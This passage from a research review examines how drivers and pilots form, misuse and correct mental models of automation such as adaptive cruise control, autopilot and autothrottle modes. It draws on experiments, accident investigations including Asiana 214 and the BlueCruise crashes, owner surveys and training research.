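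- The descriptions differed only on steering. In the event with the slowed car, the system that mattered was ACC, which was the same for everyone and could handle the situation. Several attentive drivers didn't brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do".
- Only half of the drivers had the steering event, and the analysis pooled both events.
- Russell and colleagues timed the end of each event, not the driver's first reaction. If ACC slowed the car to match the one in front, the event was over even if the driver had done nothing.
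- By the seventh run, drivers had spent about 45 minutes on public roads and six runs on the track finding out how the car really steered.

Russell and colleagues report no test of whether drivers believed the description and no measure of their situation models. They did measure trust, which rose during the study regardless of what drivers had heard and did not fall significantly after the surprise. So the favorable description seems to have made drivers take their hands off the wheel without making them report more trust in the steering. Russell and colleagues suggest that the trust ratings were less sensitive than the measures of drivers' hands and eyes.

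The descriptions also differed on a point unrelated to reliability. Only the favorable one mentioned that the steering would "reduce fatigue". A driver might have let go of the wheel because she thought the system was there to give her a rest. That would still be an effect of her mental model, which includes what she thinks the machine is for, but it wouldn't require her to predict how well the car would steer.

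The surprise had a clearer effect than the training. Afterward, drivers in every group were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel, and they looked away less, especially during videos. Here too, the surprise may have changed what they knew, or just made them more careful.

### An attempt to measure both layers

*Automated Lane Keep assist System* (Shivankar, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared situation awareness in drivers with strong and weak mental models. They used a simulated Level 3 system for slow highway traffic, at up to 60 km/h. Seven people received brief training and seven received detailed training. On each of three days, they completed a normal lap, a lap in fog, a lap with two takeover requests, and a lap with emergency braking.

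While the car drove, people played a game on a tablet. They had to find the largest of 50 circles and tap the side of the screen it was on. Shivankar assumed that anyone who wasn't playing was watching the road, and so treated slower tapping as a sign of better situation awareness. The group with detailed training tapped 0.73 times a second, compared with 0.96 for the other group, and Shivankar concluded that the detailed training had improved their awareness.

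That conclusion goes well beyond the data. A slow tapper may be watching the traffic, but may also be worried about the car, bored with the game or slow at finding circles. Tapping is a poor measure of awareness. For example, at the second takeover request, many drivers kept playing with their hands while they braked with their feet, so they had clearly noticed the request.

The statistics are also doubtful. Shivankar reports a *t* value of 3.91, which measures the difference between the groups relative to the variation within them. With seven people per group and the variation he reports, it should be closer to 1. The calculation probably treated repeated laps by the same person as laps by different people.

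Even on this measure, the groups' awareness did not reliably differ in the critical moments. The group with detailed training slowed the car more at the first takeover request, but the other group reacted faster and braked harder at the second. Shivankar suggests that the better-trained drivers knew they had ten seconds and saw no need to hurry. If so, a fast response doesn't always indicate a good mental model.

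The groups' training may have been too similar to produce a clear result. Just after training, their mental-model scores differed by only about 5.5 points out of 100, compared with 27 in the study by Gaspar and colleagues. Everyone also answered the same mental-model questions after every lap, which could have taught the less trained group what to look out for. Shivankar recommends eye tracking or SAGAT for future studies.

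## How a wrong mental model leads to wrong predictions and actions

The driving experiments mostly compared people who knew more about a system with people who knew less. But a driver can know a lot about adaptive cruise control (ACC) and still lack the one rule she needs, or know the rule and fail to use it. To find out why a driver didn't brake, an investigator has to work out which belief was wrong and where it came from.

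### Four places where the chain can break

*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* presents Endsley's classification of awareness errors. It includes three ways a person can misunderstand information they have already perceived: lacking a good mental model, using the wrong one, or relying too much on default values. Misreading the current mode is an error of perception. The examples in the table are invented.

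| Where the chain breaks | Example | False prediction | What the driver does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mental model lacks a rule | She doesn't know that ACC may not react to a stationary car | The car will brake for the stopped car ahead | Keeps her foot off the brake |
| She uses the wrong mental model | Her own car's ACC can follow traffic to a standstill, but she is in a rental car whose ACC switches off below 20 mph | The car will stop behind the traffic jam | Lets the car roll toward the jam |
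| A default value replaces an observation | She knows that mud can block the sensor, but assumes without checking that it has detected the van ahead | The gap will stay the same | Looks down to change the radio station |
| She misreads the mode | She brushed the brake pedal and didn't notice ACC go into standby | The car will hold 70 mph up the hill | Leaves the accelerator alone while the car slows in front of a truck |

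In each example, the driver does nothing because she expects the car to act. A false prediction can also lead to an unnecessary action. A driver who doesn't know that ACC slows down for merging cars may brake much harder than she needs to.

One fault can also cause another. Suppose a driver has never learned that touching the brake puts ACC into standby. She brakes briefly for a merging car, takes her foot off the pedal, and still believes that ACC is active. An investigator might record that she misread the mode, although the error began with a rule she had never learned. If she had known the rule, she would have had a reason to look at the dashboard.

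### What pilots' incident reports can show

In 1996, Debra Jones and Mica Endsley classified awareness errors in incidents that pilots reported to NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. About 7 percent involved a poor or missing mental model, 6.5 percent the wrong model, and 4.6 percent too much reliance on default values. Another 76 percent were errors of perception.

These figures seem to suggest that faulty mental models are a minor problem. That is probably right for some of the perception errors, because Endsley's classification includes cases where information was unavailable or hard to detect. Knowing more about the aircraft doesn't let a pilot read an instrument she doesn't have.

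But the largest category, with about 35 percent of all the errors, was failing to monitor available information. A pilot might not check her airspeed because a radio call distracts her, or because she believes that the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, is maintaining it. In the second case, her mental model would be the cause, but the incident could still count as a perception error.

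If *q* is the proportion of monitoring failures that began with a faulty mental model, then mental models contributed to about

18 + 35*q* percent

of the errors, where 18 is the sum of the three smaller shares. If *q* is 0.5, the total is about 36 percent, or twice as much as the classification suggests. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, because pilots often can't say why they didn't look at something.

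The reports also leave out anything pilots didn't notice, and a pilot who lacks a rule may never find out. Researchers can't tell from the shares how dangerous a particular false belief is unless they know how many pilots held it and flew without incident.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

A test-track study shows that people can fail to act even when they are looking in the right direction and have heard about the system's limits. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. In two of these experiments, 76 drivers had to avoid an obstacle themselves because the automation would not react to it, and 21 (28 percent) crashed. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the setup and analyzes what these drivers did in the last few seconds.

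Each driver sat in a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. The Volvo followed another car around a rural test track for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Beforehand, 16 drivers had read instructions about the system, and 60 had received more detailed classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to supervise the car and might have to step in, for example if there was an object in the lane. If they looked away for too long or too often, a dashboard message reminded them to watch the road.

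The obstacle was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then blocked their view until it suddenly changed lanes, leaving them about 3 seconds, or 60 meters. The Volvo neither braked nor warned them.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and only one of the 76 looked away in the last two seconds. The training was less successful, since at least 12 of the 60 drivers who received it in a classroom crashed. About half of all the drivers who crashed never started to steer, and none of them braked.

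Afterward, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Drivers also rated how much they had trusted it to handle the obstacle. The table compares the 26 who reported low trust with the 46 who reported high trust, and leaves out four in the middle. The times are medians, in seconds before the car reached the obstacle.

| | Low trust | High trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First visible sign of surprise | 7.3 | 7.6 |
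| Put hands on the wheel, if they weren't already there | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Started to steer | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Crashed | 0 of 26 | 21 of 46 |

Both groups seem to have noticed something unusual at about the same time, but those who trusted the car started to steer about 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, the car travels 16 meters in that time. The two-layer account predicts this pattern, and Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that the groups had different mental representations of what the automation would do.

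Drivers rated their trust after the event, which seriously weakens the evidence. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag may say she trusted the car to explain her mistake, while someone who steered around it may decide she never trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the results show only an association.

More than half of the drivers who reported high trust avoided the obstacle, so trust alone doesn't explain the crashes. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than other high-trust drivers, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Most of those who crashed had also watched the road less during the preceding half hour. They may have understood the situation less well before the obstacle appeared, even though they were looking ahead by the end.

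### Do hands on the wheel help?

Carmakers and regulators often require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Thirty of the drivers had to do so, and a message reminded them if they let go. Nine of the 30 crashed (30 percent), compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go (26 percent).

Pipkorn and colleagues also compared steering times among the 60 drivers with classroom training, half of whom had to hold the wheel. The drivers who had to hold it started to steer 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, and the others 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Holding the wheel saves a driver the time needed to reach for it, but that doesn't help much if she is still waiting for the car to steer. Pipkorn and colleagues add that the requirement might help in other emergencies, such as when the car steers out of its lane, because a driver who is holding the wheel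 may steer back by reflex.

### Did the drivers lack the rule or fail to use it?

The drivers had heard that they might need to act if there was an object in the lane, but they may not all have remembered this or believed it. Some may have treated it as a legal disclaimer, like the warning on a coffee cup that the contents are hot.

Others may have believed it at first and changed their minds. The car drove smoothly for half an hour, with a human secretly at the controls, so they had little reason to expect trouble. By the end, their own experience may have influenced them more than what they had learned in a classroom.

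A driver may also have remembered the rule but not applied it to what she saw. She had watched the Volvo follow the car in front around the track, so when that car moved aside, she might have expected the Volvo to move aside too. In the network example based on Kintsch's theory, a driver who had learned about a limit still made the wrong prediction if the limit's links to the situation were too weak.

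Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using a freeze probe just before the other car changed lanes and asking drivers, "Can this system avoid objects in the lane?" and then, "Will your car avoid the object ahead?" A driver who answered "no" and then "yes" would know the right rule but not be using it. If she answered "yes" to both, her stored knowledge would be wrong. The accounts drivers gave afterward can't show which explanation is right, because in either case a driver would say she had expected the car to act.

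Drivers' expectations can make them react late even when their mental model is accurate. Pipkorn and colleagues discuss a 2019 simulator experiment in which the car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control (ACC) failed without warning. Drivers using ACC braked later than those using standard cruise control. ACC normally does brake for a car ahead, so their expectation was wrong only because the system had failed. A late reaction therefore doesn't by itself show that someone misunderstands a machine.

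### What experienced pilots did not know

In a 1994 study, Nadine Sarter and David Woods came closer to separating knowledge that pilots lacked from knowledge they had but didn't use. They studied how pilots used the *flight management system*, a set of computers that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had already flown the 737 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it.

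Sarter and Woods had collected examples of problems pilots had with the system, and they built similar problems into the flight. They watched the pilots and asked questions during quiet periods, without stopping the simulation. Most pilots had no trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but many struggled with unusual ones.

Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle controls the thrust levers until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back before then without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the pilots left out the disconnection step. They expected the engines to stay at idle, but the engines would have returned to takeoff power while the pilots were trying to stop.

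Three of the 16 realized their mistake when Sarter and Woods asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods concluded that these three knew how the autothrottle worked but couldn't apply their knowledge, and that the other 13 didn't understand it. They use the term *inert knowledge* for knowledge that a person can recite but can't use when she needs it. In this case, missing knowledge seems to have been the bigger problem. But the question was a strong hint, so some of the three may have worked out the answer on the spot.

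Some pilots had a similar problem during the approach. The autopilot's approach mode could start the descent only after the pilot selected a lower altitude. Eight of the 20 pilots switched on the mode without doing this and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. Switching on the mode would normally start the descent, but they had forgotten or never learned this requirement.

Later in the approach, Sarter and Woods switched off the glideslope signal. The related symbols disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to realize that anything was wrong. This was partly a problem with the display, since people tend to be bad at noticing that something is missing. Many pilots also didn't know how to interpret what they saw, and only about half could say what the aircraft would do without the signal.

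Sarter and Woods attribute many of the difficulties to a lack of *mode awareness*, which means knowing which mode is active, understanding what each mode does and anticipating what the system will do next. The term covers both the mental model and the situation model. The pilots who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle might all have been able to name its current mode and still have lacked mode awareness.

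The study can't show how often such errors happen in real flights, because Sarter and Woods designed the scenario to provoke them. They also asked the pilots to describe many of their actions rather than perform them, and a pilot who forgets a step in conversation might remember it in the cockpit. However, the questions came at quiet moments, so the pilots had more time to think than they would in an emergency. Several said afterward that they had been unaware of these gaps in their knowledge, so a researcher who only asked how well they understood the system would probably have missed the problem.

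### Asiana 214: a mistaken model of the autothrottle

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed while landing at San Francisco, killing three people. The official investigation found that what the pilot at the controls believed about the autothrottle played an important part in the crash.

The aircraft was too high on the approach. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, the pilot chose an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude the pilots had selected, so the autopilot started to climb instead. The A320 pilots had run into the same problem when they expected their autopilot to descend and it began to climb toward a selected altitude.

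The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. The aircraft kept descending with its engines at idle, and the crew let it get too slow before they tried to abandon the landing.

The official report, *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, attributes the loss of automatic speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". He did not understand what the autothrottle does when a pilot overrides it in the active mode, or when it will switch itself on. He expected it to maintain a safe speed, so he did not add power himself.

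Looking at the mode display would not have been enough to correct his mistake, because he could have read "HOLD" and still believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The airspeed indicator would have shown him that something was wrong, whatever he believed about the modes. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the official probable cause, which includes both the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed.

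This makes the accident hard to place in Jones and Endsley's classification. An analyst could call it a failure of perception, based on the airspeed indicator, or a faulty mental model, based on the autothrottle. Both would be right, and the two errors may well be connected, since a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is maintaining the speed has less reason to check it. But the other crew members also failed to respond in time, and the report attributes the faulty mental model specifically to the pilot at the controls.

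The pilot's mistake was not entirely his fault. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. KQED reported that Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to maintain airspeed, but called their trust in the autothrottle reasonable and criticized the aircraft's design. Asiana had an interest in sharing the blame, but US and European regulators had also warned Boeing about the problem.

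### Strasbourg: possibly a misread mode

Pilots can also understand the modes correctly but be wrong about which one is active. The crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 may be an example. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the crew meant "3.3" as an angle of descent, but in the active mode it set a rate of descent, so the plane descended much more steeply than they intended.

The French commission of investigation, which published its findings in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), could not establish that this is what happened. As RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* notes, nobody ever determined how the rapid descent began. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US aviation regulator, gives the commission's main possibilities:

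- The pilots forgot to change the mode, or tried to change it and did so incorrectly. They then believed that the autopilot would follow an angle of 3.3 degrees.
- They entered the wrong value. A pilot may have mechanically dialed in the number from the briefing before the approach, even if he knew that the autopilot was set to vertical speed.
- The control unit malfunctioned, which the commission considered very improbable.

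Only the first of these explanations is a mode error. Dialing in a familiar number without thinking is a *slip*, an unintended action, and people can make one even when their mental model and situation model are both correct. If the control unit malfunctioned, the pilots' understanding of the modes may have had nothing to do with how the descent began.

Each of these explanations could be true even if the pilots understood what both modes do. The Asiana accident was different because better knowledge of HOLD would have changed the pilot's prediction.

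According to the FAA (2022), the commission recommended that the autopilot's control panel show vertical speed and angle in unambiguous units, and that the pilots' main flight display show the selected value. These changes could help both a pilot who had confused the modes and one who had dialed in the wrong number, so the commission didn't need to know which error had occurred.

After the Asiana crash, investigators could interview the pilot, so they had better evidence of what he believed than they had for the Strasbourg pilots, who both died. But a pilot may not remember what he believed at the time, or may reconstruct it from what he has since learned about the accident.

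### A hands-free driving crash in San Antonio

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) examines two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The investigators had some evidence of what one of the drivers knew.

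That driver was traveling at about 75 mph near San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024 when his car hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died. An attentive driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before reaching it. But the Ford driver had been looking at the car's central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of about one second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. The car had warned him twice in the last half minute to watch the road.

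Unlike the drivers in the Volvo experiment, the BlueCruise driver clearly had a problem with perception. The NTSB concluded that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, but stopped watching the road because of overreliance and complacency.

The investigators had fairly thin evidence of how well the driver knew the system. His lawyer declined their requests for an interview. They judged his familiarity by three facts: he had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles, and had shown that he knew about BlueCruise when he talked to Ford after the crash. A driver may learn how to use a system over many uneventful miles without learning what it will miss.

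He could also have known that he was supposed to supervise BlueCruise without knowing why it mattered in this situation. The NTSB found that the car's collision warning and automatic braking probably could not avoid a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. A driver might accept that he should generally pay attention and still believe that the car would brake if he looked away for a few seconds. The evidence does not show whether this driver believed that.

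The explanation also comes close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticized. The NTSB describes overreliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations it wasn't designed for. If the main sign of overreliance is that the driver wasn't watching the road, overreliance can't also explain why he wasn't watching. He might have looked at the directions just as much in an ordinary car. To show that BlueCruise made a difference, investigators would need to compare his glances with and without it.

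The investigators had even less evidence about what the driver in the other crash believed. That crash killed two people in Philadelphia in March 2024. She was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the investigators estimated that her blood alcohol level was well above the legal limit. The NTSB again cited overreliance, along with alcohol and probable cell phone use, but it had no information about how familiar she was with BlueCruise.

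The car's monitoring camera recorded her looking toward the windshield throughout the last five seconds, but a still image shows her holding what looks like a phone between her face and the road. Going only by where she was looking, she would seem similar to the Volvo drivers who watched an obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it, but she may never have seen the stopped cars.

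## How mental models of automation are learned and corrected

The driver in the San Antonio crash had driven his car more than 11,000 miles. Drivers do learn from experience on the road, but in most of that experience the system works.

### From one drive to a general rule

*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) combined a survey in four countries with three studies of people who had used driving automation on real roads. In Novakazi's account, a driver's mental model covers when she can use the system, what the car does, and what she has to do herself. It stays the same until she gets new information. During a drive, she interprets what she sees, hears and feels based on what she expects. The drive reinforces her mental model if the car does what she expected, but she may revise it if the car does something new.

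A driver starts forming expectations of an automated system before using it. Participants in Novakazi's study drew on other cars they had driven, the maker's reputation, news reports and conversations with friends. One had read that the system worked well in the city and looked forward to trying it there, even though it was a prototype that existed only for the study.

A driver may draw the wrong lesson even from a real surprise. Suppose adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails to react to a motorcycle in the rain, and she brakes in time. She could conclude that ACC misses motorcycles or that it doesn't work in the rain. If the motorcycle was the problem but she blames the rain, she will be unprepared for the same failure on a dry road. Novakazi gives a similar example of a driver who decides that automatic steering needs only clear lane markings and then uses it on a winding country road where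 it is unstable.

Interviews are a good way to find out where people think their beliefs came from, but they can't show how much each source affected those beliefs. Novakazi's account is therefore more useful as a list of possible influences than as a ranking.

### Why reliable automation teaches little about its limits

If a limit of ACC shows itself at random, on average once every *L* kilometers, the probability that a driver has met it at least once after *d* kilometers is

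1 − e^(−*d*/*L*).

The table gives some examples, with 15,000 km standing for roughly a year of driving.

| The limit shows itself once every | Chance of meeting it within 185 km | Chance of meeting it within 15,000 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 km | 31% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 km | 4% | 95% |
| 100,000 km | 0.2% | 14% |

So even after a year, most drivers would not have learned about the rarest limit from experience. If engineers make ACC more reliable, *L* goes up and even fewer drivers find out. A careful driver may learn less than a careless one, because if she brakes for every motorcycle herself, she never sees whether ACC would have braked.

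A driver who has read a warning starts with an advantage, but she may lose it by forgetting the warning, much as Javaux's pilots forgot rules they rarely used. She may also remember the warning but reasonably stop believing it. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 0.8 probability that ACC misses one motorcycle in five, and a 0.2 probability that it never misses any. After ACC has detected ten motorcycles in a row, Bayes' rule reduces the 0.8 to 0.30, even if the warning was true.

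Repeating the warning helps a driver who has forgotten it. A driver who no longer believes it needs to be told that ACC detects most motorcycles, so she should expect ten successes even from a system that will sometimes fail.

### Three descriptions of the same ACC

In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems reported an experiment on how drivers are affected by starting out with the wrong idea of ACC. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes it in more detail. Fifty-one people, in three matched groups of 17, drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks. They all used the same ACC, but each group first read a different description of it. One description was correct, one left out problems that drivers would run into, and one added problems that never occurred.

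While driving, drivers worked on a visual task similar to the one Shivankar later used. Beggiato reasoned that those who expected trouble would work on it less.

| First description | Mental model after use | Trust and acceptance | Attention to possible trouble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The other groups moved toward this group's model | Rose steadily | Did less of the task when a known limit might matter |
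| Left out real problems | Came to include them | Fell steadily, with no recovery | Did less of the task only after meeting the problem once |
| Added false problems | The false problems tended to fade | Started lower, then rose steadily | Declined by the second drive |

The first two groups experienced the same ACC failures, yet trust rose in one and fell in the other. Drivers seem to mind a failure much less if someone has told them to expect it. A carmaker that leaves the limits out of its description may gain a little extra trust at first and then lose it.

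The experiment is also evidence for the two-layer account, because Beggiato changed what people had read about ACC and then observed how they behaved in particular situations. Boredom could explain Shivankar's result, but it doesn't easily explain why correctly informed drivers paused when a limit they had read about was likely to matter. The measure is still indirect, because a driver may pause out of general caution without predicting what ACC will do.

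Blömacher and colleagues extended this research to cars that do more of the driving, and again studied how people's mental models change with practice after more and less accurate descriptions of the system. Novakazi cites their 2018 study as evidence that drivers with incomplete or mismatched mental models have trouble understanding a system's limits, anticipating what it will do and knowing what they are responsible for. Confusion about responsibility matters more at higher levels of automation, where the driver's duties change with the mode.

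### Ten drives on one route

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 new users in real traffic. They all read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance followed a *power law*, in which each additional drive brings a smaller improvement than the one before. In its simplest form,

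*E*(*n*) = *E*(1) · *n*⁻ᵇ,

where *E*(*n*) is how far the driver still has to go on drive *n*, and *b* is how fast she learns. If *b* is 0.5, she has 45 percent of the original distance left on the fifth drive and 32 percent on the tenth. The first four repetitions have taken her more than half the way, and the next five only a little further.

All the measures in the study leveled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and 3.5 hours of driving. Beggiato concludes that drivers need help mostly during their first encounter with the system. But they may have stopped learning because the route presented no new situations, not because they had learned everything about ACC. They might start learning again on an unfamiliar road in winter.

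Limits that drivers had read about but did not encounter tended to disappear from their mental models. This is more worrying than the fading in the simulator, where people forgot false problems and so their mental models became more accurate. The drivers on the road had learned about real limits from a real manual. After two months, they were comfortable with ACC and trusted it, but were less aware of the situations in which it might fail.

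### Six months with a new car

These drivers followed a researcher's schedule, but most owners learn on their own. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) recruited 39 people in Iowa who had just bought their first car with ACC, tested them six times over about six months, and analyzed the results for 37. Eight of the questions were about what ACC does and 15 were about its limits. Owners also rated how sure they were of their true-or-false answers.

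| Average score | At the start | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What ACC does | 89.5% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| What its limits are | 57.5% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

Owners knew what ACC does almost from the beginning. They seem to have learned something about its limits in the first month or two and very little after that, which fits the early leveling off on the test route. That improvement was uncertain (*p* = .07). The increase in their confidence was much clearer (*p* < .001), and it continued after their scores on limits had stopped rising.

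Carney and colleagues sorted the owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence. Ten were knowledgeable and confident, eight knowledgeable but unsure, and seven neither knowledgeable nor confident. The remaining 12, about a third of the owners, scored only 67 percent on average but were nearly as confident as the first group. Their confidence had risen by 18.5 points in six months, while their knowledge had, if anything, declined slightly.

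Scores rose by 15 and 25 points in the two knowledgeable groups and fell in the other two. Some of this difference is probably due to luck rather than to people learning or getting worse with experience, because the researchers formed the groups from the final test. Anyone who happened to do well that day was more likely to end up in a knowledgeable group and to appear to have improved.

The owners also had different cars, while the test described a typical ACC. An owner whose ACC stops reliably for stationary cars might be marked wrong for an answer that is true of her car. Taking the same test six times may also have made people curious about limits they would not otherwise have considered, so ordinary owners might learn even less.

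Twenty-seven of the owners then drove in the simulator that Gaspar and colleagues had used for their strong and weak groups. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they responded when ACC failed, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a connection. They knew more than the weak group and less than the strong one, and they responded more slowly than the strong group when ACC failed to detect the motorcycle. Carney and colleagues say that the owners had learned less from six months of use than the strong group had from a short, thorough introduction. That is plausible, but many people in the strong group already knew a good deal about ACC, so the comparison makes the introduction look more effective than it was.

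### Owners who don't know what their cars have

Some people own cars with ACC and don't know it. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. According to a catalogue of standard equipment, all the cars had both ACC and lane-keeping assistance, which helps steer the car within its lane. Yet 17.1 percent of the owners said their car had no ACC, and 29.4 percent said it had no lane keeping.

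Owners who have no mental model of a feature in their own car can't build a situation model that includes it. If the feature moves the steering wheel, the driver may think something is broken.

The percentages probably understate how many people didn't know, because every car was supposed to have both features and anyone who guessed "yes" counted as correct. Errors in the catalogue, or in what people reported about their cars, would have the opposite effect.

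Owners were wrong about lane keeping more often than about ACC, but they were slightly more confident in their answers on lane keeping. About 78 percent were very or fully confident of those answers, compared with 73 percent for ACC. Here too, people who had owned their car for longer were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Mohammad and colleagues reanalyzed Kim and colleagues' earlier survey of 838 drivers and looked at people who knew they were unsure. About 11 percent of people who drove less than 5,000 km a year were unsure whether they used ACC, compared with 6 percent of all drivers. Drivers under 30 and people without their own car were also more likely to be unsure. These groups may need the most help, but drivers who know they are unsure have a reason to ask for it.

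### Being right and being sure

A driver's confidence is well *calibrated* if it matches how often she is right. Suppose two drivers each answer ten questions about ACC and get six right. One was 95 percent sure of every answer, so she is overconfident by 35 percentage points. The other was 60 percent sure of each, so her confidence is well calibrated. The second driver knows no more than the first, but her doubt gives her a reason to watch how ACC responds to a motorcycle, or to look it up. The first driver sees no need to do either, so her mistakes are likely to last longer.

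Many tests don't distinguish accuracy from confidence. In *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023), Huang, He and colleagues asked 287 users of driver assistance in China to rate 49 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They scored each answer by its distance from the correct extreme, 1 or 6. A driver who is right about every statement but only slightly agrees or disagrees scores 60 out of 100. So does a driver who always answers with full confidence but is wrong about 40 percent of the statements. The average score was 60.4, which could reflect either pattern.

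Huang and colleagues classed only 27 of the users (9 percent) as having a relatively strong mental model of both ACC and lane centering. This doesn't mean the other 91 percent were dangerously ignorant, because the figure depends on how a computer grouped similar scores, and another 56 users understood ACC and the limits well but were weak on lane centering. Still, users rated their familiarity with these systems at 8.2 out of 10 on average, which seems high given their scores.

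Older surveys reviewed by Huang and colleagues suggest that this problem is long-standing. In Dickie and Boyle's 2009 survey, only 42 percent of ACC owners knew about all three limits they were asked about. In 2021, DeGuzman and Donmez found that 47 percent of owners held false beliefs, such as that ACC has no difficulty with stationary vehicles. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether owners' knowledge improved.

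### Manuals, dealers and names

Manuals can help people learn how automation works, if they read them. The new users in the on-road study learned ACC quickly after reading one. *User Education in Automated Driving* (2019), by researchers at BMW and Chemnitz University of Technology, found that both an owner's manual and an interactive tutorial helped people form mental models. But Novakazi cites research showing that drivers often leave manuals unread because they are too technical and abstract, and carmakers, unlike experimenters, can't make sure that people read them.

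In the American survey, Mohammad and colleagues asked owners why they were sure or unsure that their car had a feature. Those who were confident and right often said they had used it, and many said a dealer had explained it. Both reasons were less common among those who were confident and wrong. The difference in use doesn't prove that trying a feature corrects people's beliefs, because someone who thinks her car has no ACC is unlikely to say she has used it. The result for dealers is more informative, since a dealer can explain a feature to someone who has never heard of it. However, owners may not remember what the dealer told them, and Mohammad and colleagues cite earlier research that found dealers gave brief explanations or none.

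Names are part of the problem because carmakers use similar ones for features that do different things. "Lane keeping" could mean that the car steers continuously, that it steers only when the driver drifts out of the lane, or that it only sounds a warning. In the survey, owners who were right but unsure were especially likely to say the name was confusing, so clearer names might make some people more confident in what they already know. The survey gives less reason to expect clearer names to correct people who are confident and wrong. Drivers also can't learn from a name alone that ACC may miss a motorcycle.

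### Guided first use and practice with failures

The power law suggests that the first drive is the best time to teach someone. One driver Novakazi interviewed had learned with help from a knowledgeable colleague and felt confident using the system as a result. That is only one person's experience, and the studies of owners show that confident drivers can still be wrong. A good first lesson would need to include something ACC can't do.

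Experiencing a failure seems to be the most effective way to learn about a limit. In Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' experiment, ACC users' mental models became more accurate after a single failure. Carney and colleagues also cite focus groups in which several owners said experimenting with the system and running into its limits had helped them most. But discovering ACC's limits with stationary cars on a real road could cause a crash. Simulators and closed tracks are safer, though few car buyers have access to either.

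Beggiato's experiment suggests combining the two methods, with the warning first. Drivers who met a limit without warning learned about it but lost trust in ACC. Those who had read about the limit were ready the first time they met it, and their trust kept growing. An instructor could explain that ACC may not react to a stationary car, then use a simulator to show the learner what it looks like when ACC doesn't brake.

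The effect of a warning or a single demonstration is likely to fade eventually. Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers' knowledge faded in their studies, so they recommend periodically reminding drivers about limits they haven't encountered, for example with an electronic tutor in the car. They did not test whether reminders prevent the fading. The timing would probably matter, since a driver who sees the same message about motorcycles every morning may soon stop reading it. A reminder would be more useful to someone who hasn't encountered a motorcycle for months, or who is about to drive on a road where ACC often has trouble.

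## Displays, explanations and AI systems that change

A driver who has learned that ACC can miss motorcycles still doesn't know whether it has missed the one in front of her. She can find out in time only if the car shows her. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI that builds on Endsley's work, calls this kind of help *display transparency* and distinguishes it from *explainability*. Display transparency gives a person a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, as part of their situation awareness. Explainability provides information, usually afterward, about why the system did what it did.

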